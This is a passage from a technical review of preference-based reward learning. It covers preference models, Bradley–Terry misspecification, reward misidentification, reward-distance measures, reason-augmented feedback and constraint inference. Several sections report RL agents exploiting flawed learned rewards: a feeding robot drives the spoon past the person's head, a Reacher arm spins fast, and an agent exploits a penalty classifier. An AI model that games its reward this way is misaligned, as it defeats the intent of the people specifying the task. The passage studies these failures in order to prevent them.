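To test whether they do, the researchers taught 50 people a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The players learned what each outcome was worth in dollars, then compared pairs of three-step segments, giving 1,812 usable preferences. Regret predicted these better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where a coin toss would score 0.69. These losses correspond to giving the observed answers probabilities of about 57 and 54 per cent, so even regret was far from a precise account of people's choices.

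The regret model's advantage was clearer in the learned rewards. When the researchers split the data into sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, its rewards led to near-optimal driving more often, although the difference wasn't significant for the smallest sets. With about 180 answers or more, both models always did well. The participants had practised on the map, and the researchers excluded those who understood the task poorly, so ordinary users might be worse at recognizing good decisions.

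Regret also brings back the planning problem that using comparisons had avoided, because V depends on the best behaviour under each candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximate V by calculating the expected feature totals of a fixed set of policies in advance. For any new weights, they then estimate V from the policies in the set that score best. The approximation can be poor if no policy in the set performs well under the new reward.

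### Mistaken beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model assumes the person knows which actions are optimal. Suppose a robot is looking for treasure on the right side of a grid, and the person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. They will then prefer a trajectory that goes left. An algorithm that knows the true layout, and assumes the person does too, will conclude that they want the robot to be on the left.

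Their alternative scores a trajectory by its summed reward plus the person's estimate of the reward that will follow its final state. The algorithm learns the reward and this estimate separately, so the person's false belief about the left edge goes into the estimate, not the reward.

On a 5-by-5 grid, two simulated people had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls, and the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the researchers had removed all pairs of trajectories that ended in the same state. Such pairs sped up learning, because the estimate of what follows is the same for both trajectories and cancels out.

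The new model also works if people simply add up rewards, since the algorithm can learn an estimate of zero for every state. A summed-reward model, however, generally fails if people think ahead. If people choose by regret and have false beliefs, none of the three models reliably recovers what they want. The theorem behind the method concerns tasks that continue indefinitely, where adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which behavior is best, so it doesn't solve the problem of the robot that avoids its goal.

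*SP3O* (2026) uses a preference model between summed reward and regret. The model assumes that the person understands how the policy they are watching will behave, which they might learn from the clips, but does not know what the optimal policy would do.

A designer who can ask only a few questions can avoid much of this dispute by comparing trajectories that start in the same state and end in the same state. The values of those states cancel, so if actions have predictable results, all three scores depend only on the summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that regret and summed reward also agree for segments that start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The delivery routes share a start and an end, and if they also differ in length, the answers provide evidence about the penalty for each step.

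### When the choice model is wrong

Analysts usually fit the Bradley–Terry model whether or not people's choices follow it. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when the choices don't follow it, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

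That can be a poor compromise. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but people notice some differences more easily than others:

| Comparison | True difference in reward | Share choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% |

The majority is right every time. But if people make each comparison 100 times, A wins 120 times in total and B wins 128. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by total wins when every pair is compared equally often, so it puts B above A. Comparing A with B one and a half times as often as the other pairs would restore the correct order. An algorithm that chooses the comparisons also sets these proportions, so if its model is wrong, its choices can affect which reward it learns.

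More answers can't separate reward from attention, because the two affect the probabilities only in combination. An even split may mean that two trajectories are equally good, or that people missed an important difference. Even when the level of attention is known, more answers are needed if it is low. To identify the better of two items with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, any method needs at least 4 answers if the log-odds are 1, but at least 325 if inattention reduces them to 0.1.

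Real votes show some evidence of such a mismatch. In 15,001 votes on pairs of language models from the website Chatbot Arena, 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single reward could produce it. Chance would produce about 2.5 per cent (p = 0.008). However, the best Bradley–Terry fit lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and sampling noise accounts for more than half of that loss. The votes also combine many people and many prompts, which can produce cycles even if everyone pays full attention.

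For demonstrations, a wrong model can have much worse effects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They also question the more reassuring result of Hong and colleagues, which measures error by the distance between reward parameters. Two rewards can be close by that measure and still favour very different behaviour. The result also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true.

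Their theorems do not cover comparisons. Summed-reward comparisons don't require a model of how actions change the environment, so they avoid one of these sources of error. The regret model requires both such a model and a discount factor, so it is probably more exposed to these errors.

### What other answers can add

Absolute judgements can settle some of what comparisons leave open. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats the reward of each response as uncertain, with its own mean and spread. Comparisons can't determine the mean or the spread, because the rewards can still be shifted and rescaled, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Knowing how likely the reward is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds is enough to determine both. For example, if a normally distributed reward has an 84 per cent chance of exceeding 0 and a 50 per cent chance of exceeding 1, its mean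 is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1.

When several people make the comparisons, their reliability is also unknown. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a reliability, which is negative for someone who tends to pick the worse trajectory. Reliability takes the place of β, so the predictions depend only on its product with the reward difference. Reversing the sign of every reliability and of the whole reward therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. To rule out the reversed version, the analyst has to assume that at least one particular expert, or the group on balance, has positive reliability.

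Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people label two trajectories as incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. This differs from calling them equally good, and it is evidence that objectives conflict. The algorithm then learns a separate reward for each objective, and the designer has to specify the number of objectives.

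The extra answer makes the estimation harder. With two or more objectives, no choice model that meets the paper's basic requirements has a convex loss, so a fitting routine may stop at a solution that isn't the best. The extra answer also adds an ambiguity, because swapping two objectives in the paper's model leaves every choice probability the same. The answers alone therefore can't show which learned reward stands for speed and which for safety.

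## From 2022: rewards that predict preferences but use the wrong features

A learning algorithm can learn the wrong reward even when the comparisons contain enough information to identify the right one. If two features almost always change together, a network can predict nearly every answer from either of them, so it may rely on the wrong one. New comparisons of the same kind won't expose the mistake. It matters only when an agent finds behaviour in which one feature changes without the other.

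Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, call this reward misidentification. They define it as learning a reward that has low error on comparisons held out from training but leads an agent optimising it to behave poorly under the true reward. The reward network may rely on a distractor, a feature that has no effect on the true reward but is correlated with something that does. It may also misuse a causal feature, one that does affect the true reward.

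### Three robot tasks

The main experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot scratches a spot on a person's arm without pressing too hard.

The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then degraded it by replacing between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 trajectories of varied quality. They labelled all 52,326 pairs using the true reward instead of human judgments, always marking the trajectory with the higher reward as the better one. A network with two hidden layers learned a reward from these labels, and a reinforcement learning agent then trained on that reward for a million steps.

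| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The held-out accuracy, measured on 1,770 pairs of new trajectories, is close to the accuracy on the training pairs, so the networks hadn't simply memorised their data. The last two columns show that in all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true one. The agents had therefore found behaviour that the learned rewards wrongly rated above success, rather than failing to optimise a good reward.

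The same check can also show that a policy failed for reasons other than the learned reward. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded only a third of the time. But under the learned reward, that policy scored 191 points and the expert policy scored 816, so the failure came mainly from the agent's training. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

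More comparisons helped only in some tasks. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 0.057 to 0.603 in Feeding, but only from 0 to 0.013 in Itch Scratching.

### The spoon behind the head

The failure in Feeding is the easiest to follow. Let x be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, in metres, with negative values in front of the face and positive values behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, −|x|. In front of the face, −|x| is equal to x, so a reward that simply increases with x gives the same scores:

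| Spoon position | True distance reward, −\|x\| | Reward that increases with x |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm behind the mouth | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Every successful trajectory approaches from the front, and few trajectories go behind the head. The training data therefore contained little evidence that the reward should fall once the spoon passes the mouth. The network learned to reward the signed difference instead of penalising the absolute distance, and the robot tried to move the spoon into and past the person's head.

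The learned reward correctly ranked spilling the food below feeding the person. It failed because it rated an unfamiliar behaviour above both. In the delivery example, every route crossed the school street exactly once. Here, the spoon's position varied a great deal, but mostly over the half of its range where the two rewards agree.

Itch Scratching had the same problem with a signed distance. Its reward also favoured certain movements of two arm joints, so the robot turned the last part of its arm in circles while keeping the tool near the itch.

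### Distractors, wrong answers and hidden features

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The network also received the joint angles and their speeds as distractors. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher speeds, and the network learned to predict slightly higher reward at higher speeds.

A reward that rises only slightly with the wrong feature can do great harm outside the training data. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward. This hardly affects a comparison of trajectories with speeds below 10, but an agent that reaches a speed of 1,000 gains 10 points at every step. The Reacher agent, for example, folded its arm and spun very fast.

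Removing all the distractors greatly improved its performance, and each one the researchers left in made it worse. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the reward depends on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is a causal feature.

Wrong answers also made misidentification worse. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect user: one who errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, one who gives less weight to early rewards, one who skips pairs in which both trajectories are bad, and one who answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Held-out accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The Bradley–Terry user mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the pairs. Errors can provide extra information when a user answers the same pair repeatedly, but here each pair had only one answer.

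Hiding causal features had the largest effect in Feeding. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, it learned to reward bringing the spoon to the mouth whether or not the food stayed on it, and the success rate fell from 0.973 to 0.040. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the robot could do the task without that information, but the network needed it to learn the right reward.

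Itch Scratching remained unsolved even with no distractors, no wrong answers and every causal feature visible. The true reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had the inputs needed to learn this rule but didn't learn it. Adding a feature that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred improved performance drastically. This supports the older practice of giving the algorithm a few well-chosen features, provided that someone knows which ones to choose.

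### Held-out accuracy and trained policies

Held-out accuracy is easy to compute and doesn't require the true reward, but it tests a reward only on the kind of behaviour in the comparisons. In Tien and colleagues' noise experiments, a reward with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced a worse policy than one with 0.985. The do-nothing Atari policy that Bayesian REX overrated was a similar case, since none of the ranked demonstrations resembled it.

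Training a policy and measuring its return under the true reward tests what the accuracy score leaves out, but it takes a lot of computation. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) also describes two ways it can mislead. The policy may do poorly because of a problem in training, as in HalfCheetah, or do well only because of the test environment. For example, if the user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

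The result also depends on which agent the researchers test. Many methods train an agent while learning the reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) points out that this agent may behave well even though the finished reward can't train a new one. Gleave and colleagues saw this in a maze with two rewards learned from demonstrations. The original agents scored about −5, while new agents trained on the finished rewards scored about −27 and −31. In the same maze, a reward learned from trajectory comparisons trained new agents almost as well as the true reward did, so misidentification is not inevitable.

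### Distance between rewards

A researcher who knows the true reward can also compare it with the learned one directly. The alignment metric from earlier simulations compares their weights, but it only works if both rewards are linear in the same features. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) can compare any two reward functions that score the same transitions.

EPIC first removes potential shaping, which changes a reward's values but not its optimal policies. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

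R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. Any shaping in the first term cancels against shaping in the averages. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

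The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward perfectly. But the limit is proportional to K, which is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. They built a reward called Mirage to show this problem. It matches the true reward in a maze except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. On random behaviour, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward and the reward learned from comparisons was 0.069 away, but agents trained on Mirage failed. Adding expert behaviour extended the coverage past the wall into the remote area, and Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

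Tien and colleagues found the same dependence with learned rewards:

| Learned reward | Distance from the true reward on the comparison data | Distance on the behaviour seen in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, error-free answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, Bradley–Terry errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

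The reward learned from noisy answers looks better than the one learned from error-free answers on the comparison data, but worse on the behaviour that the agents produced. The larger network comes closer to the true reward on the comparison data but is uncorrelated with it on the agents' behaviour. Only hiding the food produced a large distance from the true reward on both the comparison data and the agents' behaviour.

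Wider coverage creates a different problem. EPIC's random draws can combine states that no real transition connects, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward may have inaccurate values there because its training didn't cover them. Its alternative, DARD, stays closer to physically possible transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) reports that both measures are unreliable when the sample covers few transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 moves.

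Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make a more basic objection in *STARC*. They measure regret differently from Gleave and colleagues and consider every pair of policies, not only the optimal ones. Measured this way, the worst-case regret is not limited by a small EPIC distance. Their own distances give both an upper and a lower limit, but computing them requires knowing how actions change the environment. All these measures also need a reward to compare the learned one with, and outside a benchmark the true reward is unknown.

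### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how much the learned reward would change if each input changed slightly. Using one requires someone who can judge whether the reward ought to depend on that input, but it doesn't require the true reward. Tien and colleagues used these maps to find the causes of their failures. In Feeding, the reward's slope with respect to the spoon's position stayed positive throughout, when it should have turned negative behind the head. In Reacher, the slope for speed was small, and they could see that speed mattered only when they also plotted how widely it varied under the trained policy.

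Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, had introduced the technique for learned rewards. They trained networks on the true reward, which should be easier than learning from comparisons. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mostly on the score display, because the displayed score changes when the player earns points. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the network relied on the ball.

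Michaud and colleagues also found a case in which a reward network had an alarming saliency map but agents trained on it still behaved well. In a grid world, an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block, which hid the block from view. The network learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. When the researchers removed the goal altogether, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. With two goals in the grid, the network's outputs were badly wrong, yet policies trained on them did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. This was because covering either goal left fewer in view, and so earned more than covering neither. The learned reward would fail if the agent could destroy the goals. A saliency map shows which inputs affect the output, but people still have to work out what an agent could do with those inputs.

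### Early attempts at a remedy

Misidentified rewards drive agents away from the comparison data, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising agents for leaving it. They trained a classifier to distinguish the comparison data from the agent's behaviour and subtracted from the reward a penalty based on its output. The agent learned to exploit the classifier as well, and performance got worse.

They also tried collecting more comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old data, and continued training both the reward and the policy. Held-out error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This was a preliminary test of one procedure, so other ways of choosing the new comparisons might work better.

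### Ranking trajectories from a fixed pool

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied the problem when no new trajectories are available. They built six small grid worlds with misleading features. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. Agents that go straight to the goal stop there, so still water predicts success even though an agent could stop anywhere. In the others, the goal usually has a particular position or colour in training but not in testing. For example, the agent must fetch a key, and most keys in the training data are yellow.

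Their method, IMPEC, builds a ranked list of trajectories. It picks the trajectory whose place in the list would give the most information about the reward network, then finds that place through comparisons with trajectories already in the list. The place determines how the new trajectory compares with all the others. Ranking 20 trajectories by repeatedly halving the list takes at most 69 comparisons and yields 190 ranked pairs, assuming no ties. IMPEC can shorten the search further by using the partly trained reward to estimate where a new trajectory belongs.

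The table gives the average true return over five random seeds, with the standard deviation.

| Task | Standard preference learning | IMPEC | Information gain on pairs | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 7.3 ± 10.0 | 14.7 ± 8.4 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 4.1 ± 6.0 |
| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 13.3 ± 8.4 | 9.8 ± 9.4 |
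| Lava, goal position varies | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 4.7 ± 2.5 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 9.9 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 1.5 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.7 |

The standard deviations are large because some seeds learned the intended goal and others learned the misleading one. IMPEC learned the misleading goal less often. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong because they used only five seeds. No method did well on the door task. Choosing individual pairs by information gain often did no better than the standard method, even though it had worked well with linear rewards.

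One wrong answer can also put a trajectory in the wrong part of the list, which mislabels many of the derived pairs. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their experiments low and name this sensitivity to wrong answers as a limitation. No ranking can help distinguish the goal from the misleading feature if the two always vary together across the trajectories in the pool.

### Asking for a reason

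In that case, the person has to supply information that a choice between trajectories can't convey. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people about individual features and uses the features they choose to mention as evidence of what matters. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and doesn't need a list of features in advance.

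A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space where a network represents trajectories. Training requires the part of each trajectory's representation along that direction to explain the preference. One version also pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for both trajectories, so that features unrelated to the reason can't account for the choice.

In the tests, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. With camera images and two tasks, a standard reward chose the correct trajectory only 17 per cent of the time in the picking task, much worse than guessing. Adding reasons raised this to 71 per cent. With four tasks, in which different colours marked the larger cube, accuracy with reasons reached 96 per cent. Without images, the standard reward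 scored 54 per cent, and giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised this to 78 per cent.

These reasons were synthetic and always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. A person may also give a plausible reason that didn't determine their choice, and the method would then build that mistake into the reward.

Another approach is to change the scene so that the features no longer coincide. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot had to learn a feature for closeness to a laptop. Corrections to the robot's movements left it unclear whether the laptop itself mattered or just its location, and none of the models learned the right feature. After a person moved the laptop away, one of the models learned it.

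### Comparing imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses no real trajectories. Its method, EARS, is designed for cases where collecting trajectories is expensive or dangerous, but it also removes many of the correlations that cause misidentification.

The features come from a structured conversation between two copies of the language model Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They start with a short task description and the code that defines the available observations. They then list possible objectives, discard those that the observations can't measure, and write the rest as small Python functions. For a pandemic policy, the features might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also guess the range of each feature's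 total over a trajectory.

An imagined trajectory is a list of totals drawn at random from these ranges, and it may be physically impossible. Each comparison uses two imagined trajectories that differ in at most two features, because the researchers expect such pairs to be easier to judge. For example, a person might choose between fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more under a looser one. Because the method draws the totals independently, no listed feature predicts another, whereas speed predicted success in Reacher.

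As with any fixed list of features, the comparisons can't reveal an objective that the models left out. The reward is also linear in the features, so in the feeding task it could represent the right preference only if the models had generated the absolute distance rather than the signed distance.

For each question, EARS selects a pair on which the rewards still under consideration disagree most. With synthetic labels, it used 1,000 error-free comparisons or 2,000 with Bradley–Terry errors, far more than the few dozen a person usually makes in robotics studies. The tests covered pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. The score is a rank correlation between the learned and true rankings of 500 real trajectories, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

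With 2,000 noisy comparisons, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 for the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 for the insulin rewards. A language model asked to write the reward directly scored 0.21 or less for one of the two rewards in every task, even when given a detailed description based on the true reward's code. It did better where the objective was simple. For one of the traffic rewards, the average speed of all vehicles, it scored 1.00 while EARS scored 0.90.

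Much of the success came from the features. When the researchers skipped the conversation and drew imagined trajectories from the raw observations, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

The synthetic labels helped EARS in a way that a real user's labels wouldn't, by passing information from the test set to the learned reward. The true rewards score real transitions, not lists of imagined totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute reward to the true ranking of the 500 test trajectories and used it to label the imagined pairs.

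A second experiment avoided this by having Gemini 3 label each pair three times, using a written description of the objectives instead of the true reward, and taking the majority vote. With descriptions that a careful person might write, EARS scored 0.85 and 0.89 for the insulin rewards, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 for direct writing. For one traffic reward, EARS scored about zero and direct writing scored 0.27. For the harder pandemic reward, EARS scored only 0.32 even with the detailed description, compared with 0.73 with synthetic labels, so the main problem there seems to have been Gemini's judgements.

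Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the learned rewards, because doing so in these environments takes a lot of computation. The 500 test trajectories came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward, so they don't include what an agent would discover by optimising the learned reward, the kind of behaviour on which the rewards in Reacher and Feeding failed. People have not yet compared the imagined trajectories, and the researchers leave open whether people can make sense of trajectories that could never happen.

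## From 2024: inferring which features are constraints

A designer can often write down the main goal of a task, such as reaching a destination quickly, but not every rule that people follow along the way. Constraint inference treats the stated goal as a known nominal reward and infers the missing rules. Researchers first did this with demonstrations, and a method introduced in 2024 uses comparisons.

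### Constraints from demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that looks for the constraints that best explain differences between expected and observed behaviour. In their example, a general model of a car allows speeds up to 500 km/h, and the nominal reward favours arriving sooner. If drivers on a particular road never exceed 100 km/h, the road probably has a speed limit. The algorithm infers hard constraints, which forbid certain states, actions or features altogether.

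The model gives each permitted trajectory a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is its nominal reward. Forbidding some trajectories leaves more probability for the rest. If a constraint removes trajectories with a total probability of p, and none of the N demonstrations is among them, the likelihood of the demonstrations is multiplied by

1 / (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose that, under the nominal reward, half of all delivery routes are expected to cross a hazard zone, but ten demonstrated routes all avoid it. Forbidding the zone makes the demonstrations 1,024 times as likely. If only 1 per cent of routes are expected to pass through some other area, and the ten demonstrations avoid that too, forbidding it makes them only 1.1 times as likely. The algorithm adds the constraint that rules out the largest expected share of routes, p, then recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

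In one test, Scobee and Sastry used recordings of people walking. They learned the nominal reward from people crossing an empty space, then used new recordings to detect an obstacle that had since appeared there.

The method can't infer a constraint that any demonstration violates. If one person out of a hundred cuts through the hazard zone, forbidding the zone gives the whole set of demonstrations a probability of zero. The method can also infer too many constraints, because forbidding a place that nobody visited never lowers the likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to environments where actions have random outcomes and tested it on 100 simulated demonstrations. After several correct constraints, the sixth one it inferred was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations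 covered.

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) replaced the single best set of constraints with a posterior over constraints. The method can learn from suboptimal demonstrations, and even from isolated state-action pairs. The posterior also shows which constraints are still uncertain, so an algorithm could use it to choose the next query.

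Most of this work assumes that the nominal reward is known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. A driver may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit or because driving faster is unpleasant. Fixing the reward in advance removes this ambiguity, but any mistake in the reward can lead to inferring a constraint that doesn't exist.

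The usual procedure is also slow because it repeatedly trains a policy under the current constraints, compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations and adjusts the constraints. The same need for repeated planning made Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning impractical for Atari games, and comparisons avoid it in the same way.

### Limits and penalties

A constraint can also be soft, allowing some violations. Liu and colleagues define a soft constraint by a cost, such as the number of hazard entries, and a limit on its expected total. To find the best policy within the limit, a standard technique subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a number λ:

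reward − λ × cost

The algorithm adjusts λ until the policy just meets the limit. Once λ is fixed, the constraint is then a penalty weight, and the problem looks like ordinary reward learning.

A limit and a penalty still generalise differently. Suppose the delivery robot may enter the hazard zone on at most one trip in ten. On a map where the hazardous short cut saves two minutes, the penalty λ that enforces this limit is 2. On a map where it saves ten minutes, λ is 10. The penalty needed to enforce a fixed limit therefore depends on the map. If someone would instead trade one hazard entry for two minutes on any map, the penalty is fixed and the acceptable rate of entry depends on the map.

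### The PBICRL model

Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (PBICRL) infers penalties. Papadimitriou and Brown introduced it in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, where the reward of a state s with features φ(s) is

R(s) = (wₙ + c ∘ wₚ)·φ(s)

The nominal weights wₙ are known. Each feature also has an unknown penalty weight in wₚ and an unknown indicator in c, which is 1 if the feature is a constraint and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∘ means that each penalty weight is multiplied by its own indicator. For the delivery robot, wₙ might be (1, 0), which gives one point per minute saved and ignores hazards. With c = (0, 1) and a hazard penalty weight of −2, the reward weights become (1, −2). The first penalty weight has no effect because its indicator is 0.

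The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model with one change. Demonstrations can differ in length, so Papadimitriou and Brown replace each trajectory's total reward with its average reward per step. This turns the number of violations into a rate, which can change the order of two trajectories. Suppose each step costs 1 point and each violation costs 10:

| Trajectory | Steps | Violations | Total reward | Reward per step |
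|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 1 | −30 | −1.5 |
| Long | 100 | 2 | −120 | −1.2 |

The long trajectory takes five times as long and has twice as many violations, but its average is better because the violations are spread over more steps. Someone who judges trajectories by their totals would prefer the short one. Any penalty for violations lowers the short trajectory's average more than the long one's, so an algorithm that models people as comparing averages would have to treat this answer as a mistake or as a sign that the person likes violations. This problem doesn't arise if all trajectories are equally long, because averaging then only divides β by their length.

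### The sampler

PBICRL explores the possible indicators and penalty weights by MCMC:

1. Start with random indicators and random penalty weights.
2. Pick a feature at random.
3. Either flip its indicator or add a small random number to its penalty weight. A preset schedule determines which.
4. Calculate the likelihood of all the preferences under the new values.
5. Accept or reject the change by the usual MCMC rule, but with the likelihood in place of the posterior probability.
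6. Return to step 2.

At the end, the algorithm returns the MAP estimate of the indicators and penalty weights. Each step takes little compute because none of them trains a policy.

This acceptance rule leaves out the prior, which amounts to assuming that all penalty weights, however large, are equally plausible, as are all sets of constraints. The MAP estimate is then the set of values with the highest likelihood. The rule also doesn't restrict the sign of a penalty weight, so an indicator of 1 can mark a feature that raises the reward.

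### Two forbidden regions

In the simplest test, a point moves across a plane towards a goal while avoiding an orange region and a much worse red one. The four features are the inverse of the distance to the goal, entry into the orange region, entry into the red region, and an indicator that the point hasn't reached the goal. The true weights are [1, −10, −100, −1]. The algorithm knows the nominal weights [1, 0, 0, −1] and has to infer the two penalties.

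The researchers provided 60 good trajectories, 60 bad ones and 60 very bad ones. Each trajectory is preferred to every trajectory in a worse group, which gives 10,800 pairwise preferences. They compared PBICRL with Bayesian preference learning (BPL), which is also given the nominal weights but has no constraint indicators. Both methods used the plain Bradley–Terry model, with all margins set to zero. The results are averages over five random seeds.

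PBICRL identified both constraints and estimated weights close to the true ones, although the red penalty was still too small. BPL also gave penalty weights to the inverse distance and to the time before reaching the goal, neither of which is a constraint.

Averaging per step may explain part of BPL's error. The episode ends when the point reaches the goal, so the fourth feature equals 1 at almost every step of every trajectory. Its average hardly varies, so the comparisons contain very little evidence about its weight. BPL starts this weight at a random value and has no prior pulling it towards zero. But the comparisons contain just as little evidence about whether the feature's indicator should be 0 or 1, so PBICRL's correct answer for this feature probably comes more from how the sampler explores than from the preferences.

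The size of the penalties is uncertain for a different reason. In the delivery example, the person accepted a hazard entry to save time when they chose D over B, and only that choice set an upper limit on the hazard penalty. If the point-mass groups follow the constraints exactly, a trajectory with a worse violation is never preferred for reaching the goal sooner. Arbitrarily large penalties then fit the data at least as well as the true ones, and once the reward differences are large, the likelihood barely changes as the penalties grow. Papadimitriou and Brown brought the red penalty closer to its true value by requiring larger margins between some groups.

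They ran a similar test with a simulated Fetch robot arm, where the penalties were −20 and −100. On the project page, they report that the arm violated the constraints less with PBICRL's weights than with BPL's. Those PBICRL weights came from the version with adjusted margins, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the indicators.

None of these tests involved human participants. Trained agents generated the trajectories, and the researchers sorted them into groups that reflected the true penalties. The researchers also supplied exactly the right nominal reward. The tests therefore don't measure how much harder the problem would be if a user sorted some trajectories wrongly or a designer misjudged the value of reaching the goal quickly.

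### Finding the location of a constraint

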